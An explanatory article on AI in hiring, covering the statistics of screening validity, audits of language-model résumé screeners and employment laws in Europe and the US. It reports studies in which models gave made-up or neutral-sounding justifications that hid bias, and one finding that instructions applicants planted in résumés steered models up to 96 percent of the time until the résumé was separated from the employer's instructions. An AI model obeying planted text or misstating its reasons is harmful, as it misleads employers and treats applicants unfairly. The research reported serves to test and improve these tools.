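Researchers usually measure a hiring method by its predictive validity, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. A validity of 0 means that the scores are useless and 1 means that they are perfect. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, then:

expected performance of those hired = validity × their average score

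Both quantities are in standard deviations above the average applicant. The top 10 percent of applicants have a mean score about 1.75 standard deviations above average. If an employer hires them, their expected performance is 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above average if the validity is 0.2, and 0.70 if it is 0.4. If a standard deviation of performance is worth ten sales a month, doubling the validity brings in 3.5 more sales a month per hire.

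The table applies this to an employer that hires 50 of 500 applicants. The last column shows how many of the 50 applicants who would have performed best are hired.

| Validity | Average performance of those hired | Share of applicants the average hire would outperform | Best 50 applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 64% | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 76% | 13 |
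| 1 (perfect) | 1.75 | 96% | 50 |

An employer should be very pleased to move from 0.2 to 0.4. The improvement is less impressive for applicants, because the employer still turns away 37 of the best 50. A tool can therefore be far more accurate than a recruiter and still wrongly reject most of the best applicants.

The benefit also depends on how selective the employer is. If it hires half of its applicants, those it hires score on average only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the same improvement in validity is worth less than half as much per hire. Employers with hundreds of applicants per job therefore gain most from a better tool, and they also leave most applications unread.

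### The applicants an employer never sees at work

Validity is hard to measure because employers only see how well the people they hired perform. If a recruiter rejects everyone without a degree, the company can't determine from its records whether that was a mistake, and a tool trained on those records can't learn it either.

Even the data on the people hired can mislead. Suppose a tool's scores would have a correlation of 0.4 with job performance if all 500 applicants were hired, but the employer hires only the top 50. Those 50 all have high scores that differ little, so other influences on performance matter more. If the employer compares their scores with their performance, it will find a correlation of only about 0.18. It might conclude that a good tool is mediocre and stop using it.

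In a study published in 2018, Hoffman, Kahn and Li examined managers who could overrule the recommendations of a job test. According to a summary by Aka and colleagues, managers who did so hired people who stayed for less time than those the test would have selected. This is evidence that managers are often wrong when they say they can see something in a candidate that a test misses. But length of stay is an imperfect measure of whether a manager chose badly, because someone may leave early for a better employer.

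Li, Raymond and Bergman studied algorithms that deliberately try unfamiliar candidates. An algorithm that always picks people who resemble past successes never learns about anyone else. For example, it may predict a 60 percent chance of success for a graduate of a familiar college and 55 percent for someone from a training course it has rarely seen. An exploring algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it may interview the second candidate, and the outcome, good or bad, will improve its later predictions. The researchers simulated several algorithms on past applications. Avery and colleagues report that, in this study, algorithms would have picked candidates with more potential than the recruiters did. However, a simulation has to estimate how candidates who weren't interviewed would have done.

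Later work has used real hiring decisions. In a 2020 study by Bo Cowgill, a machine-learning résumé screener selected better candidates than human reviewers and gave more interviews to people with unconventional backgrounds, according to Aka and colleagues. By randomly assigning applicants to two hiring processes, researchers can compare how many successful employees each produces from similar pools, without needing to know how rejected applicants would have performed. Avery and colleagues instead addressed this lack of data by following applicants into jobs with other employers.

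The recruiter with 480 unread applications could run a much simpler check by reading 20 of them, picked at random. If two deserve an interview, that suggests about 48 missed candidates among the 480. With so small a sample, the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 150, but the employer could narrow the range by repeating the check for each vacancy.

### Can a language model pick the better résumé?

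Many employers now give résumés to a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Real résumés don't come with a correct answer about who is better qualified, so the researchers created résumés for which they knew the answer. They used AI to write a résumé that met a job's requirements, then made stronger or weaker copies by adding or removing one, two or three relevant qualifications.

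When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger one about 99 percent of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87 to 93 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 83 to 90 percent, depending on which AI had written the résumés. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, was right in 50 to 59 percent. For most models, nearly all errors were failures to choose either candidate, which are fairly harmless if a person then reviews the candidates. On real résumés adapted in the same way, accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points.

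So the better models can pick the stronger candidate when one has everything the other has and more. This is easier than most hiring decisions, because real applicants usually have different strengths. Several models also often picked one of two equally qualified candidates instead of judging them equal, sometimes citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. An employer loses little from an arbitrary choice between equals, but the rejected candidate might reasonably object to the made-up reason.

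How well a model chooses also depends on how the employer sets it up, so an accuracy figure is of little use without a description of the set-up. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended on which came first. Without safeguards, instructions to the AI that an applicant had planted in a résumé worked up to about 96 percent of the time. Clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions cut this to below 6 percent.

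### Race and sex

Most audits of résumé screening send a model pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or some other sign of race or sex. Economists had long tested human employers the same way. A large American field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

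*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated this design with fourteen language models and about 24,000 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, including Claude Haiku 4.5 by 0.7 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 3.0 points, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

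AI models can still favour applicants by race or gender. Given 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants with identical qualifications, Llama-3.1-8B would advance about 30 more of the Black applicants, which is unfair to the White ones. The size of the gap can also change with the instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias in simple tests of models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they added a real company's description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12 percent, in favour of Black and female applicants. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this, and the models gave neutral-sounding explanations in their written reasoning. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports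 that five models reading Japanese résumés preferred women, even when instructed to ignore name and gender.

Some audits may exaggerate the bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) made nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) choose between otherwise identical candidates of different ethnicities for Australian jobs. When the models had to pick a winner, candidates from some ethnic groups appeared to succeed only 39 percent as often as Anglo candidates. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94 percent of the pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. The models had mostly been picking whichever résumé came first. Roy and colleagues also found little or no bias by name in the four models they tested.

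The researchers used different models, instructions and ways of answering, so their results are less contradictory than they look. The results suggest that an employer cannot rely on somebody else's audit, however recent, and should test its own set-up with its own job adverts. Removing names does not reliably hide an applicant's ethnic background. Chen and Xiao found that models could infer it about three-quarters of the time from descriptions of hobbies and community work, although this barely affected the suitability scores the models gave.

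Tests with made-up résumés cannot show what happens to real applicants. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, which screened people through online games rather than résumés. It recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90. American regulators may suspect discrimination when that ratio is below 0.8.

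But the regulators' guidelines apply to each job separately, and 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Averages can easily hide this. Imagine that one job accepts 80 percent of White and 60 percent of Black applicants, and another accepts 50 percent and 60 percent. With equal numbers applying to each, the overall rates are 65 and 60 percent, a ratio of 0.92, even though the first job has a ratio of 0.75. (The researchers also found that the same people faced repeated rejection more often than chance would predict.)

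Pymetrics's models are an example of the missing-outcomes problem. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. The model therefore learned what existing staff were like, which may be quite different from what makes someone good at the job.

### Age and disability

There is much less evidence on age. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that nine of ten models leaned towards older workers, but it tested whether they agreed with statements, for example that organisations benefit more from hiring younger people. A model might disagree with that statement and still mark down an applicant who graduated in 1985.

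Disability bias also remains underexamined, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026). In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave models candidates who differed only in their answer to the voluntary disability question that many American application forms include. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. An employer could easily prevent this by withholding the answer from the model, but that would not help someone whose résumé reveals a disability in another way, such as a long absence for treatment. Disabilities are also too varied for researchers to test for bias by swapping one name for another.

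### Models that prefer their own writing

Applicants increasingly use AI to write their applications, so an employer's model may be judging text it wrote. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or combining its choice with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent.

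Few employers would notice this advantage, because the résumés that benefit probably look good to a human reader too. It is also hard to defend, since using the right chatbot is not a qualification for most jobs.

AI's advantage over human writing will matter less if everyone uses AI, but the choice of model may then matter. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, and nine of those models scored them. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12. Small models that can run free on a laptop did worst in both cases. In the worst combination, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones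 because of which model had written their letter.

Some evaluators favoured letters they had written even when they were also given the CV, notably DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5-mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference. It is hard to recommend any evaluator as neutral in general, though, because Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased of the nine when given only letters and the least biased when also given CVs. Employers should give cover letters little weight, which is more practical than looking for a neutral evaluator.

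### Which parts of hiring could AI do?

The case for AI is strongest in interviewing. Large-scale evidence from real jobs shows that, for simple roles with many applicants, AI can ask the questions at least as well as recruiters can. Decent evidence also suggests that it can score recorded answers better than they do. For assessment, results from Aka and colleagues suggest that AI is useful for checking whether applicants have the technical skills they claim, as long as the check doesn't put too many of them off. Sourcing has had less attention, but Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2017 experiment by John Horton in which algorithmic recommendations helped employers in an online labour market fill more vacancies. A poor sourcing recommendation wastes some time but needn't exclude anybody.

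Employers most want help with screening, but that is where the evidence for language models is weakest. Cowgill's results suggest that a specialised algorithm can screen better than people. An employer that pastes résumés into a chatbot can't assume the same benefit, because the audits mostly test whether a model handles artificial pairs sensibly, not whether its choices turn out well. An employer could reasonably let such a model decide the order in which a recruiter reads applications, provided the recruiter also reads a random sample from the bottom of the list.

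None of the recent interview experiments let AI make the final offer. AI produced its best results with recruiters making that decision, which is an argument for keeping it human. But the experiments didn't test whether AI would do as well alone, and older research on managers who overrule tests gives little reason to expect that the recruiters contributed much.

Better experiments could settle that disagreement, but however accurate the tool is, someone still has to decide how many good applicants an employer may fairly miss. If the tool's validity is 0.4, an employer that shortlists 50 of 500 applicants will include about 13 of the best 50. If it shortlists 100, it will include about 22, so it has to hold 50 more interviews to find nine more of the best applicants. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much the applicants' chances matter compared with the employer's time.

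## Where do current laws put the line in hiring and firing?

Laws on AI in hiring regulate how much of the decision a machine may make, not how many good applicants an employer may miss. European law mostly covers decisions a machine made alone. California's new law on firing also covers decisions in which the employer relied mainly on the machine, and Colorado's law covers any decision in which the machine's output made a difference. Colorado's law applies to far more hiring software than European law does, but employers may keep using that software. Several of these laws passed in 2026 and take effect in 2027.

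### When a machine decides alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has since 2018 given people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if another law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. The employer must then normally let the applicant reach a person, give their side and contest the result.

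The recruiter who read the top 20 of 500 ranked applications didn't consider the other 480 individually, so Article 22 probably covers those rejections. The employer would struggle to rely on consent, because few applicants would dare to refuse, and Dagnino notes in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro* that consent normally doesn't count in such unequal relationships. The employer could argue instead that automated screening was necessary. In their guidelines, the EU's data protection regulators accept this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but it is much harder to make for 500, which somebody could read in 25 hours at three minutes each.

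In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court rejected that argument because it would leave a gap in borrowers' legal protection. The lender would be the only one responsible for the decision, but it could not explain the score. An employer might make a similar argument, that its tool only produced a score and a person acted on it.

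The case was about credit, but its reasoning also fits companies that score job applicants for employers. If a recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 70, the score is arguably the decision, even though a person clicks the button. It is less clear how strongly a recruiter must draw on a score before the judgment applies, though the 480 have a strong argument because only the ranking counted against them.

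Italy has added a stricter rule for final decisions. Under Legislative Decree 179, in force since 23 October 2026, an employer that uses AI may not hire, dismiss, discipline or assess someone solely on the basis of automated processing. A person with effective and independent authority must make the final decision. Legal 500's *AI At Workplace* (2026) explains that an employee cannot waive this requirement by consenting. A dismissal that breaks the rule is void. Dagnino thinks the decree adds less than it seems to, because Article 22 already ruled out most such decisions. Under the decree, employers can no longer claim that a contract made an automated decision necessary.

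However, the decree does not treat searching for and selecting candidates as a final decision, even when it ends someone's candidacy, according to National Law Review's *Italy’s Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions*. In the example, a person must choose which of the five interviewees to hire, but the rule doesn't protect the 480 applicants rejected earlier.

Automated rejection can still be illegal in Italy. Data protection and discrimination law continue to apply, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, so the 480 can invoke Article 22 and argue about its exceptions. They may have less right to an explanation than employees do. In Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026), the lawyer Ugo Ettore Di Stefano finds it unclear whether the decree's right to an explanation covers applicants.

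Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a more permissive rule, in force since February 2026. An employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions to reject applicants by machine alone. The employer must still tell them about the decision and let them comment on it, have a person intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

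An example from *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection* shows the difference. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, wrote this draft guidance under the old rule and is now reviewing it. In the example, an IT company uses scores from an automatically marked test to eliminate half of its applicants before any human considers them. Under the draft guidance, this is unlawful unless an exception applies. Under the new Act, the company could generally do it if it offered the safeguards.

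In another example from the ICO, software that is 99.9 percent accurate screens 20,000 applications for a graduate scheme and wrongly eliminates about 20 suitable people. The ICO lets the employer accept this error rate only if all of those people can challenge the result. This is a procedural red line, since the duty applies even when the software is almost perfectly accurate. The right to challenge helps most when applicants can check for themselves whether they meet the criteria, such as having a degree.

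### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to what people use it for. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants too, but only where the system uses biometric data such as a face or voice. An AI interviewer may therefore score what an applicant says, but it may not judge from her voice whether she is nervous.

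The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work is the clearest prohibition in European employment law, because neither consent nor a human reviewer makes the practice legal. The Act's preamble gives two kinds of reasons for the ban. The first is doubt about whether such systems work, particularly across cultures. The second is their intrusiveness, combined with the power employers have over workers. A perfectly accurate system would resolve the first concern but probably worsen the second.

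The Act classifies most other hiring software as high-risk, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates, as well as tools used to promote, monitor or dismiss staff. Suppliers will have to manage the risks and design the software so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign that oversight to trained people with authority to intervene, and tell applicants that they are using such a system. People will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, a deadline cited by a union leader in Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026). They don't stop an employer from rejecting 480 people automatically, though Article 22 still might.

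### California's rules for firing and for hiring

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers only discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't protect the 480 applicants. According to the National Law Review, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or supervisors' evaluations.

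Suppose a warehouse scores its employees on productivity and wants to dismiss the ten with the lowest scores. The employer breaks the law if it lets the software dismiss them on its own. If a manager relies mainly on the scores, someone must check each of the ten cases. If the reviewer finds that one employee scored badly only because the software counted sick leave as idle time, the employer may not use that score. It must tell the others in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result.

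The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and employers will no doubt argue that their managers considered other factors. But once somebody shows that an employer used such a system in the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The basic penalty is only $500 per violation, though public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. A union can waive the requirements in a collective agreement if the agreement protects workers in other ways, including against algorithmic discrimination.

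California's privacy regulations cover hiring, and their rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. These rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the employer uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

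The recruiter with 500 applicants may well pass this test for the top 20. For the other 480, the recruiter analysed only their position in a list, so the tool probably did replace human decision-making. The rules apply only to fairly large businesses, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million or those that process the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households. A covered employer would have to notify applicants in advance and, on request, explain how the tool reached its output and how the employer used it.

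Normally an employer would also have to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person. Hiring tools are exempt if employers use them only to assess whether someone can do the job, and if they work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. The legal line therefore depends partly on whether the tool works, and applicants have fewer rights when it does. The exception also gives employers a reason to find out whether their tools work, which few can now show.

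A third set of California rules applies no matter how much a person was involved in the decision. According to the law firm Seyfarth, civil rights regulations in force since October 2025 apply existing employment discrimination law to automated tools, including those that only help people decide. If the ranking unlawfully disadvantages older applicants, for example, the employer can't defend itself by saying that a recruiter read the top 20.

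### Colorado's material influence test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets the broadest test. It covers consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027 in which an AI output has material influence, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The act applies to employers of any size.

The act leaves out low-stakes and routine decisions, such as scheduling and customer service triage, unless they materially influence someone's access to a job, a home or anything else the act covers. AI could therefore book interviews freely, but probably couldn't reject candidates for being unavailable on a particular day. Grocery orders and flight changes fall entirely outside the act.

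On 19 November 2026 the state's Department of Law adopted rules that make the test stricter for employers. The rules presume that an output such as a score or ranking has material influence if the employer reviews it before or during the decision (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). One example is a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies even to this manager, who can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate cannot.

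To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence that the person independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer departed from the AI's output also helps. This makes some sense, because someone who never disagrees with a tool may not be thinking. But a recruiter may also agree with a good tool because it is right, and an employer could easily arrange a few token disagreements to create a record.

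An employer can't avoid the act by hiding the scores from the people who decide. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output can also count as having material influence if the employer uses it to narrow the information that people consider, or to decide without meaningful human involvement. In the law firm's example, an AI ranks several hundred applicants and a manager mostly interviews those with the highest scores. The firm concludes that the ranking may well have had material influence.

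So the employer with 500 applicants would almost certainly be covered. It might rebut the presumption for the 15 people whose applications the recruiter read and rejected, but it has no evidence of any review for the 480. It would have to:

- tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a tool, for which a prominent notice on the application page is enough
- explain the decision and the tool's role to each of the 480 within 30 days of rejecting them
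- answer requests for more information within 15 days, and let people correct factual errors in their data, though not the scores themselves
- offer a human review where commercially reasonable, confirming each request within 10 days and finishing within 45

AI may not assist in the human review. If 48 of the 480 ask for one and each takes ten minutes, the reviews take eight hours. If all of them ask, the reviews take 80 hours, more than three times as long as reading their applications at three minutes each would have taken. An employer that refuses because of the cost must support its refusal with specific evidence, and the National Law Review (2026) lists the possible harm to the applicant among the relevant factors. A more basic problem is that an applicant who hears on day 30 and asks for a review straight away may wait until day 75 for the result, and somebody else may have the job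 by then.

The act excludes tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review. If an AI condenses each application to three lines and leaves out an applicant's best qualification, the recruiter may reject that person without knowing why they looked weak. The summary has influenced the outcome as much as a low score would have, but the employer could argue that the act doesn't apply because the tool never scored anyone. The employer couldn't argue this if the recruiter had asked an ordinary chatbot to rank the same applications.

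Enforcement looks weak. Applicants cannot sue under the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

The attorney general can't currently enforce the act. The AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court, and a court order bars enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion to block it. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file that motion, which gives it until about 17 December. The act still takes effect on 1 January, so an employer that ignores it is relying on the lawsuit to succeed.

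### Audits and disclosure in New York City and Connecticut

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers hiring and promotion but not dismissal. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

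The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, much as researchers did with the pymetrics records. It does not have to cover age or disability. The law sets no passing score, though a bad result could help someone suing for discrimination.

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The ranking was the only criterion for the 480, so the law should apply. An employer can avoid the law by treating the score as one of several equal factors, which makes the test much narrower than Colorado's.

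Under Connecticut's 2026 act, employers have had to disclose in their official notices of mass layoffs since 1 October whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The rule could embarrass employers and give the public better information about AI and jobs, but it doesn't stop employers from letting AI choose whom to lay off.

### What each law does for the 480

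| Law | What it forbids | What the 480 unread applicants get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | Probably protection from automated rejection, or a way to contest it |
| EU AI Act | Inferring emotions at work | Notice and human oversight of the tool, from December 2027 |
| Italy, Decree 179 | Solely automated final decisions | Nothing from its human-decision rule, which excludes screening |
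| Britain, 2025 Act | Most solely automated decisions that use sensitive data | Notice, and a way to contest the result |
| California, SB 947 | Disciplining or dismissing someone solely by AI | Nothing |
| California, privacy rules | No type of decision | Notice and an explanation on request; usually no appeal if the tool works |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No type of decision | Notice, an explanation, correction of data and, where reasonable, human review |
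| New York City, Local Law 144 | Using a tool without a recent bias audit | Notice and a published audit |

Italy's decree and SB 947, the two new laws that most firmly reserve a decision for people, do not cover the 480. Most of the laws that do cover them let the machine decide but attach duties to its use. Article 22 is the main exception, though its own exceptions make its effect uncertain.

This pattern has a practical reason. A person can check ten dismissals in an afternoon, but having a person make every screening decision would remove most of the tool's benefit. Dismissal also takes away a job that someone already has.

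### Can applicants sue the company that made the tool?

Applicants in the United States have also sued under older discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and never got one. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the discrimination case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of their traditional role in rejecting candidates. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

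Neither ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* found that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. But the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent could matter a great deal where many employers use the same tool. An applicant rejected by 100 employers would struggle to sue them all, and no single employer can see the pattern of rejections.

Colorado's act also tries to stop suppliers and employers from passing the blame to each other. In discrimination cases under state law, courts must divide the fault between them according to what each did wrong. A contract that makes one side cover liability for the other's discrimination is generally void.

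Two job applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold* in a California state court in January 2026. They argue that Eightfold's scores of how well people match a job are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background checks. If a court agreed, employers would have to get an applicant's permission before obtaining such a score, and show them the report before rejecting them because of it. Eightfold disputes the claims.

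Under this argument, as under the SCHUFA judgment, the law would regulate the company that produces the score. Applicants also would not have to prove how much the AI influenced the recruiter's thinking, which is difficult to do. An applicant who sees the report can point out that it lists the wrong employer, whether a person or an AI made the final decision.

### What counts as human review?

Nearly all of these laws depend on human involvement at some point, but they differ in what the person has to do and what the employer gains from it.

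| Rule | What the person must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Decree 179 | Make the final decision with effective and independent authority | The decision can stand |
| Britain, ICO draft guidance | Review the output, give it no undue weight, and be trained and able to overturn it | The decision is not solely automated |
| California, privacy rules | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | The rules on automated decisions don't apply |
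| California, SB 947 | Corroborate the output from the underlying data or other evidence | The employer may use the output |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Consider the primary evidence, know the tool's limits and main factors, not default to its output, and have training and authority to override it | The employer has provided the review that a rejected applicant can request |

In California, an employer can avoid the privacy rules on automated decisions completely by having a qualified person properly involved from the start. This gives employers a strong incentive to keep people in the process, but also to exaggerate what those people do. Colorado has no general exemption for decisions that a person reviews, according to BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). If the AI system's output still affects the result, the employer owes applicants the same notices and chance to have the decision reviewed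 again.

None of the definitions sets a minimum time per case or a rate at which reviewers must disagree with the tool. That leaves room for dispute, but the manager who approves 200 dismissal letters in ten minutes would struggle to meet any of them.

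## Does human review keep the decision in human hands?

In September 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the US National Labor Relations Board about a worker the company had fired from a Baltimore warehouse for missing productivity targets. The letter, quoted by NZ Herald, said that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". The system automatically generated a termination notice for any worker who received two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total, within 12 months.

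Amazon denied that software fired anyone and said an outside lawyer had got it wrong, according to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that the company also said supervisors could override the process. About 300 of the warehouse's roughly 2,500 full-time staff lost their jobs for inefficiency in about a year.

The letter and the denial could both be true. If the system issued a notice and a supervisor could cancel it, the dismissals were at L4, where a person has a veto. If no supervisor ever cancelled a notice, the dismissals were effectively at L5. To tell which, we would need to know how many notices supervisors cancelled.

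Laws that rely on human review likewise protect workers and applicants only if reviewers do overrule the machine, and in the right cases.

### Why reviewers agree too easily

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even conscientious people are prone to it. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 100 applicants, two of them wrongly. A recruiter who spends three minutes checking each rejection needs five hours to find the two mistakes. After 40 correct rejections in a row, most people would read the next one less carefully, and a deadline or a second task makes this worse.

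Disagreeing with the tool is also riskier for the recruiter than agreeing with it. Colleagues will ask questions if the recruiter overrules a rejection and the new employee turns out badly, but nobody will know if the recruiter accepts a wrong rejection. The order in which the recruiter sees information probably matters too. A recruiter who has already seen a score of 31 out of 100 may read a career gap as a warning sign, while the same gap may look harmless after a score of 88.

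Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models the decision to check. A recruiter can follow the AI, or make an effort and find out the truth. The effort is worthwhile only if the AI leaves enough doubt:

check the applicant if C < p < 1 − C

Here p is the probability that the applicant is good, given the AI's output, and C is the cost of checking as a share of what a correct decision is worth. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks only applicants with a 10 to 90 percent chance of being good. A more precise AI puts more applicants outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer. In the model, the recruiter makes no mistakes with a useless AI, because checking everyone is worthwhile, or with a perfect AI, because there is nothing to correct. Mistakes happen in between, when the AI is accurate enough that the recruiter skips some checks but is still wrong about some of the unchecked applicants.

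Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so each one had a correct answer. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI that they knew was right about 75, 85 or 100 percent of the time. Recruiters with the 85 percent tool made less accurate decisions than recruiters with the 75 percent tool, who spent longer on each application and were less likely to simply follow the recommendation. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

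Dell'Acqua concludes that an employer may sometimes get better results from a worse AI. That may be true, but few employers will buy worse software to keep their staff attentive. It would be more sensible to check whether the recruiter improves on the better tool's results, and to change the recruiter's task if not.

### Can people correct a biased tool?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for interview. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two White and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Everyone chose once without AI, then three times with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased.

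The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant picked more White than non-White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
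| Only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and extreme bias nearly as closely. The recommendations influenced even some participants who rated them as poor. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make people about 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for bias training.

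The participants weren't recruiters, and they had a reasonable excuse for following the AI: the candidates were equally good, so doing so didn't harm the imaginary employer. The bias was also hard to see in a single list, because a fair tool that picked two of the four good candidates at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time. Someone who reviews one decision at a time will therefore struggle to notice discrimination, however careful they are, because it shows up only across many decisions.

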